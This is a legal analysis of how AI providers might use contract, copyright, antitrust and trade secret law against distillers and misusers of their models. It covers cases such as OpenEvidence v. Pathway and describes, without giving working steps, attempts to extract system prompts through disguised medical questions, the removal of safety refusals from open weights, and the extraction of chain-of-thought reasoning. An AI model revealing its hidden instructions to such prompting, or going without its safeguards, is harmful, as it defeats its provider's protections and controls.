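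Rules about accounts look even less likely to be overridden. A promise not to register under a false name or resell an API key concerns access to the service, and someone can break it without copying anything. A provider suing the distiller might therefore base its claim mainly on the false accounts and present the training as a consequence. It would then have to show that the false names, and not simply the copying, caused its losses.

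Courts are divided on whether contracts can ban reverse engineering. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit held that copyright law preempted a Louisiana statute that let software companies forbid customers to take their programs apart. But in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering. It is also unclear whether collecting a model's answers counts as reverse engineering.

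Safety restrictions have the best chance of surviving. In Henderson and Lemley's example, a group uses ChatGPT to write replies to social media posts for a disinformation campaign, and OpenAI sues. OpenAI's complaint is about the deception and the damage to its reputation, which have little to do with copying, even though the group's copying and display of text that OpenAI does not own seems to favour preemption. Henderson and Lemley compare this to *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), in which the Ninth Circuit let surfers sue over a photograph of them because the clothing company had used their identities to sell shirts. The same reasoning should protect a ban on making a sexual image of a neighbour, where the harm is to her privacy.

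Some rules that sound responsible would be harder to enforce. The image generator Midjourney once threatened to "collect that money from You" if a user's infringement of someone else's copyright cost it money. Henderson and Lemley think it would be odd to let a company sue over infringement of a copyright it doesn't own. They also warn that Alsup's reasoning could apply to true safety restrictions, because these too restrict the use of material that nobody owns. They expect public policy to decide such cases and think courts should enforce the restrictions unless a company is using safety as a cover for a commercial aim. A defendant could accuse Anthropic of this over its ban on Chinese-owned companies.

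### Why a court might enforce a training ban anyway

The comparison with *Genius* has weaknesses. Genius showed its transcriptions to anyone who visited the site, whereas the distiller has to open accounts, accept terms and often pay. The text also doesn't exist until the provider's computers generate it. A contract negotiated between two large companies would also fall within the category that Alsup set aside.

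A provider can also point out that it does not forbid copying. Its customers may copy, publish and sell their outputs, and they promise only not to use them for one purpose. Henderson and Lemley accept roughly this argument for safety restrictions. They reject it for competition restrictions because training a rival means copying the outputs and making something new from them, which copyright law regulates, while impersonation injures a particular person. That reasoning is persuasive if the court already follows the Second Circuit. A court that follows *ProCD* would not need this distinction, because the customer's agreement is enough.

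Many ordinary business contracts also restrict copying, such as confidentiality agreements and subscriptions to databases of facts. A broad preemption rule could disrupt them, and a judge may prefer to leave such a large change to Congress.

Another, more technical argument against preemption is that text from a model has no author, so it may not be a "work of authorship" and may fall outside section 301. Henderson and Lemley cite several courts for the view that the section covers uncopyrightable material, so that companies can't use contracts to win back what copyright law denies them. Their example is the facts in a book, however, and a book has a human author. In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit held that section 301 didn't preempt a claim over stolen ideas, because ideas fall outside copyright's subject matter. If courts treated outputs the same way, the provider's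 lack of copyright would make its contract easier to enforce. Henderson and Lemley consider *Dunlap* wrong. Lawyers writing on JD Supra made a related criticism of Alsup's opinion, asking how a restriction on usernames and likes could conflict with a statute that doesn't cover them.

The EU's highest court has accepted a version of this argument. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), it held that EU database law did not stop the airline from restricting the use of flight data through its website terms, because no copyright or database right protected the data. National law can still limit such terms, but a European distiller could not rely on having an equivalent of section 301.

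### *Reddit v. Anthropic*

Anthropic is on the other side of this argument in a lawsuit that Reddit, the discussion site, filed in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied its users' posts to train Claude. Reddit's five claims are breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to its computers, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. It does not claim copyright infringement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* quotes an intellectual property lawyer, Vivek Jayaram, who thought Reddit was avoiding copyright claims because they "are harder to prove". Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract.

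Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit was really making a copyright claim. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court. She accepted that Reddit's posts were probably the kind of material copyright covers, but held that none of the five claims was equivalent to a copyright claim. The claims arose from matters such as "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access" and Reddit's privacy promises to its users.

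Reddit's victory is narrow because Thompson decided only which court should hear the case. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that although Thompson wrote that the court "finds" the two companies bound by Reddit's user agreement, she was relying on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the contract theory "an allegation of a bargain", though he agreed with Thompson that the agreement lets bots visit the site but not scrape it.

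Anthropic then asked the state court to dismiss the claims. In its June filing, quoted in MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026), Anthropic described the rights Reddit was asserting as "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those in the Copyright Act, a phrase that covers both kinds of preemption. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on August 12. Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, thought Kahn was receptive to Reddit's privacy argument, but Kahn did not indicate how he would rule.

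Judges in New York have been more willing to find some of these claims preempted. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein ruled that copyright law preempts unjust enrichment claims over the training of language models, as Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025) explains. Another New York judge dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims against Perplexity and SerpApi for the same reason, according to Mealey's *Judge: Perplexity, SerpApi Must Face Reddit's AI Scraping Claims* (2026). Neither kind of claim depends on a promise by the defendant, so these rulings are weak evidence of how courts would treat contract claims.

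A win for Anthropic against Reddit could make Anthropic's own terms harder to enforce. A distiller could use Anthropic's arguments against it, and under the doctrine of judicial estoppel, a court may stop a party that won with one argument from taking the opposite position in a later case. Anthropic could reply that Reddit's posts are public and belong to the people who wrote them, whereas Claude's customers get their answers through an account. A Reddit win based on its promises to protect users' privacy would help providers defend safety restrictions more than competition restrictions, since a ban on training rival models doesn't protect anyone's privacy.

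### Antitrust and restraint of trade

Antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers. A lab shut out by a provider could argue that the provider's model is an essential facility, meaning something rivals cannot do without, but US courts rarely accept this argument. A federal judge rejected it in 2020 when hiQ, a data analytics firm, used it to demand access to public LinkedIn profiles. Henderson and Lemley think a condition on dealing is easier to attack than a refusal to deal, particularly if the condition is a promise not to compete. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a judge let a suit proceed on allegations that LinkedIn gave better API access to companies that made such a promise.

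The challenger would still have a lot to prove, because courts judge most restrictions of this kind by the rule of reason. They weigh the harm to competition against the business justification, and a plaintiff normally has to show that the company has market power. Several companies sell strong models, and DeepSeek lets its customers train on the outputs, so a developer who dislikes one provider's terms can use another provider. The provider would also argue that it needs the ban to stop competitors from free-riding on research it paid for. Its position would be weaker if it had agreed with other providers to impose the ban or to cut off the same customers, because antitrust law treats joint action by competitors more harshly. Similar wording in the providers' terms does not prove such an agreement.

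California law voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful business. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's supreme court held that the rule of reason also applies to such restraints between businesses, so they are not automatically void. The breadth of the clause could therefore matter a great deal. Anthropic's commercial terms, unlike OpenAI's consumer terms, go beyond rival models to any competing product or service. Read literally, they cover a customer who asks Claude to fix the billing page of a rival chatbot, and they reach more products as models take on more kinds of work. A court might well accept a ban on distillation and refuse to enforce the rest.

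The doctrine of copyright misuse also limits copyright owners. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a software company's copyright because its standard licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. But misuse is a defence to copyright claims, so a provider that has no copyright and sues only for breach of contract may avoid it. These doctrines are unlikely to override a ban on building weapons, because such a ban doesn't keep competitors out of the market.

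### Companies that trained on other people's data

AI companies trained their models on billions of web pages, in some cases perhaps against the sites' terms, and many defend this as fair use. Henderson and Lemley argue that it would be "an uncomfortable asymmetry" to then let these companies restrict how others use their models' outputs. The Ninth Circuit raised a similar concern about LinkedIn in 2022, warning of "information monopolies" over data that platforms do not own and "themselves collect and use". Alsup relied on that passage, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling* reproduces.

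A plaintiff's inconsistency is not in itself a legal defence. A judge can refuse an injunction to a plaintiff with "unclean hands", but the misconduct must be closely related to the dispute, and scraping a newspaper's website has little to do with a lab's false accounts. The charge of inconsistency could still influence a judge weighing the public interest or the purposes of copyright law.

Providers can answer that learning from public writing is different from copying a competitor's product. A Third Circuit ruling gives them some support. The court held in September 2026 that ROSS Intelligence could not claim fair use when it trained a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries. According to IP Update, a legal blog, the court gave only limited weight to the summaries' mainly conveying facts and legal principles. But Westlaw's owner had a copyright to enforce, and a distiller that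 copies text nobody owns does not need a fair use defence.

A provider that won such a case would also give every website that bans scraping a precedent to use against AI companies. Henderson and Lemley suggest this is why Google had not acted against the companies that were reportedly scraping YouTube in breach of its terms. Google's main business depends on collecting other people's pages, and a ruling that made website terms easier to enforce could hurt it more than the scraping did.

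## Licences on downloadable model weights

A provider that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a user by closing their account. Once it publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own computers, where the provider can't see their prompts or cut off their access. Someone can also download the weights, alter them and post the new version on a public hub such as Hugging Face, and thousands of people may then use it without ever dealing with the provider.

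Safeguards trained into a model don't last long once people can download and modify its weights. Henderson and Lemley cite a study in which cutting three per cent of a model's weights could remove them. Someone who wants to make sexual images of his neighbour therefore needs no jailbreak. He can strip out the refusals himself or download a copy that someone else has already stripped, and then use it with no account and no log. The provider's only remaining restraint is the licence that came with the file.

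### What the licences restrict

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) is one of the best-known licences of this kind. A person accepts its terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission. Everyone else may use, change and redistribute the model for free, as long as they follow a separate policy on forbidden uses.

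Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits military use, espionage, weapons development, malware and the removal of safety measures. It also prohibits some ordinary business uses, such as operating "transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Anyone who redistributes the model must include a copy of the licence, and users agree not to let others use it in prohibited ways. If a user breaks any term, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

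Meta has mostly given up its competition restriction. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences barred customers from using outputs to improve other language models, but Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1. The distiller that needs thousands of false accounts to train on Claude's outputs could therefore train on Llama's openly. Under the Llama 4 licence, a developer who trains a model on Llama's outputs and releases it must start the new model's name with "Llama".

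Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are a family of standard licences that any developer can adopt. The image generator Stable Diffusion made them widely known in 2022. They let people copy and modify a model freely but forbid a list of uses. The Stable Diffusion 2 licence, which Henderson and Lemley quote, bars users from generating false information "with the purpose of harming others" and from using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

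RAIL's clause for passing these rules on is stronger than Meta's. A distributor must include the use restrictions as an enforceable term in its own agreement with the next user, and must do the same for any modified version. The original Stable Diffusion licence counts a model trained on Stable Diffusion's outputs as a modified version, so on paper the restrictions also cover distilled models. The same licence reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this right has little practical effect once someone else has a copy of the file.

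Chinese developers have moved away from safety restrictions of this kind. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence modelled on RAIL that banned military use. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, a short open-source licence with no use restrictions. Moonshot added one paragraph to the MIT licence for Kimi K2 in July 2025. It required companies to display the model's name if their products using it had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The requirement also covers products built on modified versions. Someone using K2 to design a weapon would not have breached the licence, although Moonshot's terms for its hosted service forbid many kinds of content.

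Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a more commercial licence. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, the company now asks US companies that sell access to the model to sign agreements with Moonshot, and some have. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers from using the models or their outputs to train a competitor to Kimi.

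### Whether anyone owns the weights

These documents are written as copyright licences, and a licence is permission to do something the owner could otherwise forbid. Meta licenses whatever "intellectual property or other rights" it owns in the model. If Meta has no copyright in the weights, anyone who obtains a copy may use it without permission, unless a contract or another law prevents them.

US copyright excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation. Henderson and Lemley think weights could fall under this exclusion as purely functional, because they work as instructions for converting an input into an output. Copyright also requires a human author. This rule excludes most model outputs, and it is an obstacle to protecting weights too, because a training algorithm sets each number.

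The provider's best argument for copyright in the weights is that its engineers made many creative choices when they selected the training data, designed the model's structure and decided which answers to reward. Copyright also protects compiled software, even though another program produced it, but compiled software is translated from text a programmer wrote, and weights have no such source. Photography may be a closer comparison, since the photographer owns the picture even though a camera records it. But an engineer can't predict any particular weight, whereas a photographer can see and compose the scene. Choosing a good training method therefore looks more like an idea than the kind of expression copyright protects.

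The provider may own copyright in other parts of the release, such as the manual and the code that runs the model. That gives it little control because, as Henderson and Lemley note, a competent programmer can usually rewrite the code. In Britain, copyright might cover the weights themselves, under the 1988 provision on computer-generated works. But copyright is territorial, so a British copyright would not help Meta against copying in California or Beijing.

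The question appears to be untested in US courts. A US company normally has to apply to register a work before it can sue for infringement, so the Copyright Office would probably consider the question before a court does.

### Conditions and promises

Even a provider with a valid copyright would have to show that breaking the licence infringes that copyright. Courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the permission to copy, and promises, which the user makes in return for that permission. Copying the work without meeting a condition is infringement. A user who breaks a promise still has permission to copy and owes only contract damages, which may be a nominal sum such as a dollar for a safety restriction.

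The leading case on conditions is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for programming the chips in model locomotives. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and copyright notices, which the licence required. The Federal Circuit held that these requirements were conditions, because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met them. Katzer had therefore copied without permission, and Jacobsen could seek an injunction for infringement even though he had charged nothing for the software.

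Two years later, in *MDY v. Blizzard*, the Ninth Circuit set a limit that matters more for usage policies. MDY sold a bot that played the online game *World of Warcraft* while its owner was away, and Blizzard's terms banned bots. The court held that the ban was only a promise. It added that breaking a licence infringes copyright only if the user exceeds the permission in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. The judges feared that otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by banning it in the licence.

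Under these two cases, the rules on redistribution are the easiest to enforce through copyright, because distribution is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. RAIL lets users distribute the model "provided that" they pass on the restrictions, the wording that decided *Jacobsen*. Meta's requirement to include the licence also concerns distribution, though it is phrased more like a promise. The safety restrictions are harder to enforce through copyright. Meta's policy begins "You agree you will not use", and planning an attack does not itself exercise any of the owner's exclusive rights. Meta could argue that running the model copies the weights into the computer's memory, but Blizzard's players also copied the game into memory as they played, and the ban on bots still failed as a condition.

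A start-up that omits the licence file when it redistributes Llama may therefore be closer to infringing copyright than an army that uses Llama to choose targets. Redrafting the licence could turn a promise into a condition, but it would not satisfy the second half of the *MDY* test.

Meta can get around this problem by terminating a user's licence for breach. Any further copying is then without permission, whatever the original breach was. Meta would have to find the user first, and it would still need a copyright. The original Stable Diffusion licence doesn't offer this option because the permission it grants is irrevocable, although the provider could argue that the permission was always subject to the use restrictions.

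Meta used the clearest language for a restriction that has little to do with misuse. It does not grant rights in Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people or companies based in the EU. Because they have no permission at all, Meta would not need to argue over whether the restriction was a condition or a promise.

### If there is no copyright

Without copyright in the weights, the licence can operate only as a contract, which is less likely to bind people as copies spread. Someone who clicked "I Accept" on Meta's website has agreed to the terms. Someone who got the model from a hub, with the licence in an accompanying text file, may have agreed by using it, but Meta would have to prove adequate notice. Someone whose copy came without the file has probably not agreed to the terms.

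US contract law creates another difficulty, since a promise normally binds only if the other side gives something in return. Someone who downloads the model from Meta gets the model itself, but someone who obtained it elsewhere gets only Meta's permission to use it, which they don't need if the weights aren't protected by copyright.

RAIL tries to solve this with a chain of contracts. Suppose a developer releases a model to a start-up, which modifies it and passes it to a hobbyist, who uses it to harass someone. If the start-up included the restrictions in its own licence, it can sue the hobbyist, but it has lost nothing and has no obvious reason to sue. If the start-up left them out, through carelessness or dishonesty, the developer can sue the start-up, but the restrictions don't bind the hobbyist or anyone who later gets the model from the hobbyist.

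Even a user who downloaded the model directly from Meta would owe it very little for misuse, because Meta gives the model away and so loses no fees. The contract claim may also face the same preemption defence as a claim over outputs. The licence includes an indemnity clause, but it is not among those that survive termination, so terminating a dangerous user's licence might weaken Meta's claim to be repaid for later lawsuits.

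Contracts work better against companies that host a model for others. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, far too much for an ordinary computer. Most people will use the model through a hosting company, which can be identified, has assets and has signed an agreement. The host can also suspend its customers. The restrictions in the Databricks terms are therefore enforceable in practice, though the ones quoted above protect Moonshot's business and do nothing to prevent harm.

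### Violations and attempts at enforcement

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama. Their paper described fine-tuning the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather and process intelligence. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* had listed "Military, warfare" among its prohibited uses.

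No lawsuit followed. Meta would have had to prove that the researchers had accepted its terms, though they could have obtained the file from anyone, and that it had suffered a loss. Reuters could not establish whether the tool worked well, and a Meta executive doubted that so little data could have added much. Days later, Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. It was free to make that exception, but doing so made the ban look more like a choice of which armed forces to help than a principle about warfare.

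Meta had been quicker to act over a leak. It gave the first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks. In March, Meta sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright takedown notice against a tool for downloading the weights, and GitHub removed the tool. Takedown notices cost little to send, and websites usually comply without a court ruling on whether the copyright exists. They can make a model harder to find but can't retrieve the copies people already have. Meta was also using its notice to control distribution, not to enforce a ban on a harmful use.

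The clearest evidence that the licences have done little against abuse comes from image generators. Henderson and Lemley found that licences for open image models almost universally prohibit sexual images of people who haven't consented, yet they knew of no developer that had sued over such images. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued over websites that used altered open models to "undress" people in photographs. People had visited such sites more than 200 million times in six months, according to the lawsuit, as cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) in *SB 1000*. The City Attorney relied on California's unfair competition statute, so the case didn't depend on who owned the weights or had accepted a licence.

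### California's AI Transparency Act

Policymakers have nevertheless treated licences as a form of regulation. When a US Commerce Department agency asked in 2024 how open models might affect safety and rights, Meta cited its Llama 2 policy as one of its protections. The agency later discussed whether the government should review and approve licences before developers release weights. California wrote a licence term into law.

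California's 2024 AI Transparency Act requires providers to embed a hidden, machine-readable label in the images, video and audio their systems generate, but not in text. The original version, which Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment* reproduces, also required a provider that licensed its system to make the licensee promise to keep the labelling function. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled it, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The licensee's duty to stop came from the statute, so it applied whether or not the provider had a copyright.

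Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) gives August 2, 2026 as the date these duties began, after a delay from January. In June, GitHub had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in objecting that developers couldn't comply because open-source licences are irrevocable. Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, replied that GitHub had misunderstood how such licences work. Some, including the widely used GNU General Public License, end when a user breaks them. He also considered the argument moot because the AI systems in question are not free software.

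The legislature largely accepted the objection and passed an amendment, SB 1000, which became law on September 30, 2026 and took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that a provider must now notify licensees of their duties under the Act. The provider has no duty to monitor licensees, but if it knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that the system no longer complies, it has 72 hours to either end that licensee's authorisation or send a notice of non-compliance. A licensee that receives the notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must inform the state's attorney general.

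The current Act therefore relies much less on licences than the original did. A provider whose licence is irrevocable can send the licensee a notice instead of revoking it, and state law requires the licensee to fix the system or stop using it. This is close to Henderson and Lemley's recommendation that legislatures forbid harmful uses directly instead of relying on private terms. But California has done so only for labels. Meta's bans on weapons and espionage are still private terms, except where another law forbids the same conduct.

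The duty to act on a known licensee also misses the people hardest to control, since a provider rarely knows who has downloaded its weights. SB 1000 made that duty much broader by removing a threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. From January 1, 2027, the Act will also bar hubs from knowingly offering a system that lacks the required labels.

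Under California's SB 1000, a hobbyist who publishes a modified image model is now subject to the same labelling rule as a large company. The label must be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only to the extent technically feasible. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, an August blog post about the bill, pointed out that anyone with the weights can disable the labelling in an afternoon. Depending on how a court interprets the feasibility limit, the rule might exempt open-weight image models almost entirely or make them illegal to publish in California.

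## Trade secret claims over outputs and hidden prompts

Publishing a model's weights ends any claim that they are secret. A provider that keeps its weights and methods secret may be able to sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a 2016 statute that lets companies bring trade secret cases in US federal court. Most states have similar laws.

The DTSA would solve several of the problems a provider has with its contract. It covers people who never accepted the provider's terms, such as a lab that buys material from a transfer station, if they knew or had reason to know that the seller had obtained a secret improperly. Copyright law doesn't preempt it, because section 301 displaces only state law. A court can make the defendant hand over its gains and, if the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, award additional damages of up to twice the original amount.

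Courts disagree about awarding damages for saved development costs, which are probably a distiller's biggest gain. In 2020 the Seventh Circuit upheld a $140 million award against Tata, an Indian technology company, for the development costs it saved by using an American software firm's confidential documents. In 2023 the Second Circuit threw out a $285 million award for saved costs in another software case, partly because the owner could still profit from its secrets. A provider whose model keeps selling after a distillation campaign would face the same objection.

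### What the provider must prove

To be a trade secret under the DTSA, information must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Its owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner must then prove misappropriation, meaning that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret and knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy.

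A distiller that opens thousands of accounts under fake names has misrepresented itself, so a provider may find improper means fairly easy to prove. Identifying a secret that the distiller took is harder.

### Reverse engineering

The DTSA excludes reverse engineering from improper means, so a company may buy a rival's product, take it apart and use what it learns. Without this exception, a trade secret would work much like a patent. A patent stops everyone else from using an invention, but the inventor must publish the details and loses the exclusive right after about 20 years. A trade secret can last forever, but it doesn't protect against anyone who works it out honestly. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court gave this weakness as a reason for letting state trade secret laws operate alongside federal patent law.

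OpenAI and Google both ban reverse engineering in their terms. A customer who ignores the ban breaches the contract but may not be liable for taking a trade secret. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a company had downloaded a trial copy of a competitor's software, accepted a licence that banned reverse engineering, and then reverse engineered the software. A federal judge in California held that this was not "improper means" under the state's trade secret statute. Justice Carlos Moreno of the California Supreme Court had warned in 2003 that treating such a breach as improper means would let companies use consumer form contracts to rewrite the statute, and then sue people who had never accepted the contract.

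Whether a contractual ban on reverse engineering can support a trade secret claim depends on where the provider sues. The Texas statute treats reverse engineering as proper "unless prohibited", which gives such a ban much more force. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive lets anyone study a product that its owner has made available to the public, but if the product isn't public, a valid contract can restrict someone who lawfully possesses it. A chatbot that anyone can sign up for with an email address seems publicly available, while a model that a provider supplies privately to one company does not.

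Even where the ban has no effect, a distiller may lose the reverse engineering defence because of how it gained access. Under the official commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, on which most state statutes are based, a person must acquire a product honestly before reverse engineering it, for instance by buying it on the open market. A lab that lied about its name and location to get an account would struggle to meet that standard.

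A ban on reverse engineering also does little to show that a trade secret exists. In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), Rutgers law professor Camilla Hrdy considered a company that adds "no reverse engineering" to its terms and then releases its AI to the public. She thought that information users can easily get out of the model shouldn't really count as a trade secret.

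### Weights and system prompts

Unpublished weights are the clearest secret a provider has. They are expensive to produce, few people can see them, and a competitor with the file could run the model at once. An employee who copied that file would be an ordinary trade secret defendant. But as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a distiller never sees the weights and instead trains different ones to produce similar answers.

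A system prompt is easier to extract because it is part of the model's input in every conversation. OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, sued three competitors in 2025 over alleged attempts to obtain its secrets through prompts. It filed the first suit in February against Pathway Medical, a Montreal company, and Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie.

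OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accused Mullie of registering with a Florida health professional's identification number. OpenEvidence limits the public to two questions a week but gives verified health professionals unlimited access. It alleged that on November 9, 2024, Mullie entered dozens of prompts that disguised requests for the model's instructions as medical questions. OpenEvidence demanded in December that Pathway stop, and alleged that Pathway then tried to get in again. OpenEvidence also sued for breach of contract, computer fraud and circumvention of technical locks.

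OpenEvidence had a fairly good argument that it had taken reasonable measures to keep its system prompt secret. It said it had encrypted its code, trained the model to resist requests for the prompt, and shown the prompt only to the handful of employees who worked on it. All its employees and consultants had signed confidentiality agreements.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) countered that Mullie had used his own name and email address and, as a Canadian doctor, had no American identification number. It said the allegations centred on one 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. Pathway also said that OpenEvidence's technical lead had posed as a credentialed physician to open a Pathway account.

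Pathway argued that the trade secret claim should be dismissed for two reasons. First, Massachusetts courts expect a plaintiff to describe its secret clearly enough for a lay person to understand and to distinguish it from public information. OpenEvidence had not shown the court its prompt, even under seal, and had relied on words such as "brain" and "crown jewel". Second, OpenEvidence had alleged only attempts to get the prompt, and an attempt is not misappropriation.

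The argument about attempts is strong against a claim for damages, but the DTSA also allows injunctions against threatened misappropriation, so OpenEvidence might have won an order to stop the attempts. Criminal trade secret law also covers attempts. Effective safeguards leave a provider with less basis for a damages claim. OpenEvidence tried to avoid this problem by alleging, on information and belief, that Pathway had obtained at least fragments of the prompt over several months, but its complaint quoted none of the chatbot's replies.

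The judge never ruled on the motion. OpenEvidence had sued Doximity, a professional network for doctors, in June 2025, and in August Doximity announced that it was buying Pathway. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case on October 23 because it was more efficient to pursue the allegations in the Doximity suit. It dropped the case without prejudice, so it can sue again.

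OpenEvidence had also sued Veracity Health in June. On October 31 it told a federal court in California that the companies had settled. The terms were not immediately available. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) noted that this left only the Doximity suit. Neither the Pathway nor the Veracity case produced a ruling on whether prompting a model to reveal its instructions is misappropriation.

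Some experts doubt that most system prompts are valuable enough to qualify as trade secrets. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bloomberg Law that they are "a really thin layer of instructions" on top of an existing model. He called extracting them a competitive sport and a common form of reverse engineering. Pathway Medical noted that Anthropic publishes its chatbot's system prompts. A claim would look stronger if the prompt reflected years of clinical testing and the defendant had lied to get access to it, roughly as OpenEvidence alleged.

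Another law professor, Eric Goldman, expected an arms race over what counts as reasonable measures to protect a secret. He recalled *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), in which an appeals court held that photographing a half-built chemical plant from an aeroplane could be an improper way to obtain a trade secret. Aerial photography was expensive then, but now anyone can look at Google Earth. A safeguard that was reasonable against last year's jailbreaks could similarly become inadequate, though Goldman thought a court would at some point decide that a model's maker had done enough.

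### Ordinary answers and *Compulife v. Newman*

A model's ordinary answers are much harder to call secret, because anyone with an account can get them and can generally publish them. OpenEvidence accepted that competitors may study each other's outputs, which it called "the proper subject of benchmarking". It compared this to a soda maker buying a rival's drink and tasting it.

The best precedent for a provider is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife sold insurance agents access to a database of life insurance premiums and ran a public website where anyone could get free quotes from it. The defendants, who ran a competing service, hired a hacker whose bot requested quotes for every combination of personal details in two postcodes and collected more than 43 million quotes in four days. The trial judge rejected the claim over this scraping because each quote was public.

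The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and neighbouring states, sent the case back to the trial court. It reasoned that the database could be a secret even if no single quote was, and that taking enough quotes must at some point amount to taking the database. Compulife had allowed people to look up as many quotes as they could by hand, but a bot could collect far more, and using one might count as improper means. In 2024 the court upheld a ruling that the defendants had misappropriated the database.

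A distillation campaign resembles the conduct in *Compulife*. The campaign Anthropic linked to Alibaba was of comparable size and relied on false accounts. Sokhansanj thinks the best trade secret argument against distillers is that they use coordinated proxy accounts to learn more than an ordinary customer could. He still thinks it fails, because each answer is of a kind that a legitimate user could get, and because *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

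The more important difference is that Compulife's database existed before anyone scraped it, and every quote was a piece of it. A model generates its answers on request, the possible answers are unlimited, and no collection of them amounts to the model's weights.

A provider could reply that the secret is the way its model turns any question into an answer. Distillation works because enough examples let a rival approximate this. But a court would want the provider to separate the secret from what it shows the public, and the provider sells the model's behaviour. Learning to imitate a product by studying its behaviour is also close to the ordinary meaning of reverse engineering. Distillation is common among American companies too. Sokhansanj recalls that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models.

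*Compulife* probably does not extend to distillation in general, because most distillers want the model's skill at coding or reasoning, which is not stored as a list of answers. It could apply to a chatbot that answers from a private database if a competitor asked enough questions to rebuild the database.

### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Providers often hide this text or show only a summary, because it is useful for training other models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, described methods that use chains of thought as among the most urgent forms of distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

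Sokhansanj accepted in July 2026 that the trade secret argument would change if distillers could obtain full, nonpublic reasoning chains, but wrote that there was "no evidence that's happening". In September the NSA, CISA and FBI listed chain-of-thought extraction among the Chinese firms' advanced tactics. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* adds that the agencies accused DeepSeek of prompting models to narrate their reasoning step by step, despite the providers' restrictions.

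That accusation does not necessarily contradict Sokhansanj. When asked to explain its reasoning, a model writes a new explanation, which may differ from the hidden text. The explanation may be just as useful for training, but in trade secret law it looks like an ordinary answer. The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek distilled also includes Claude 3.7, which showed customers its reasoning.

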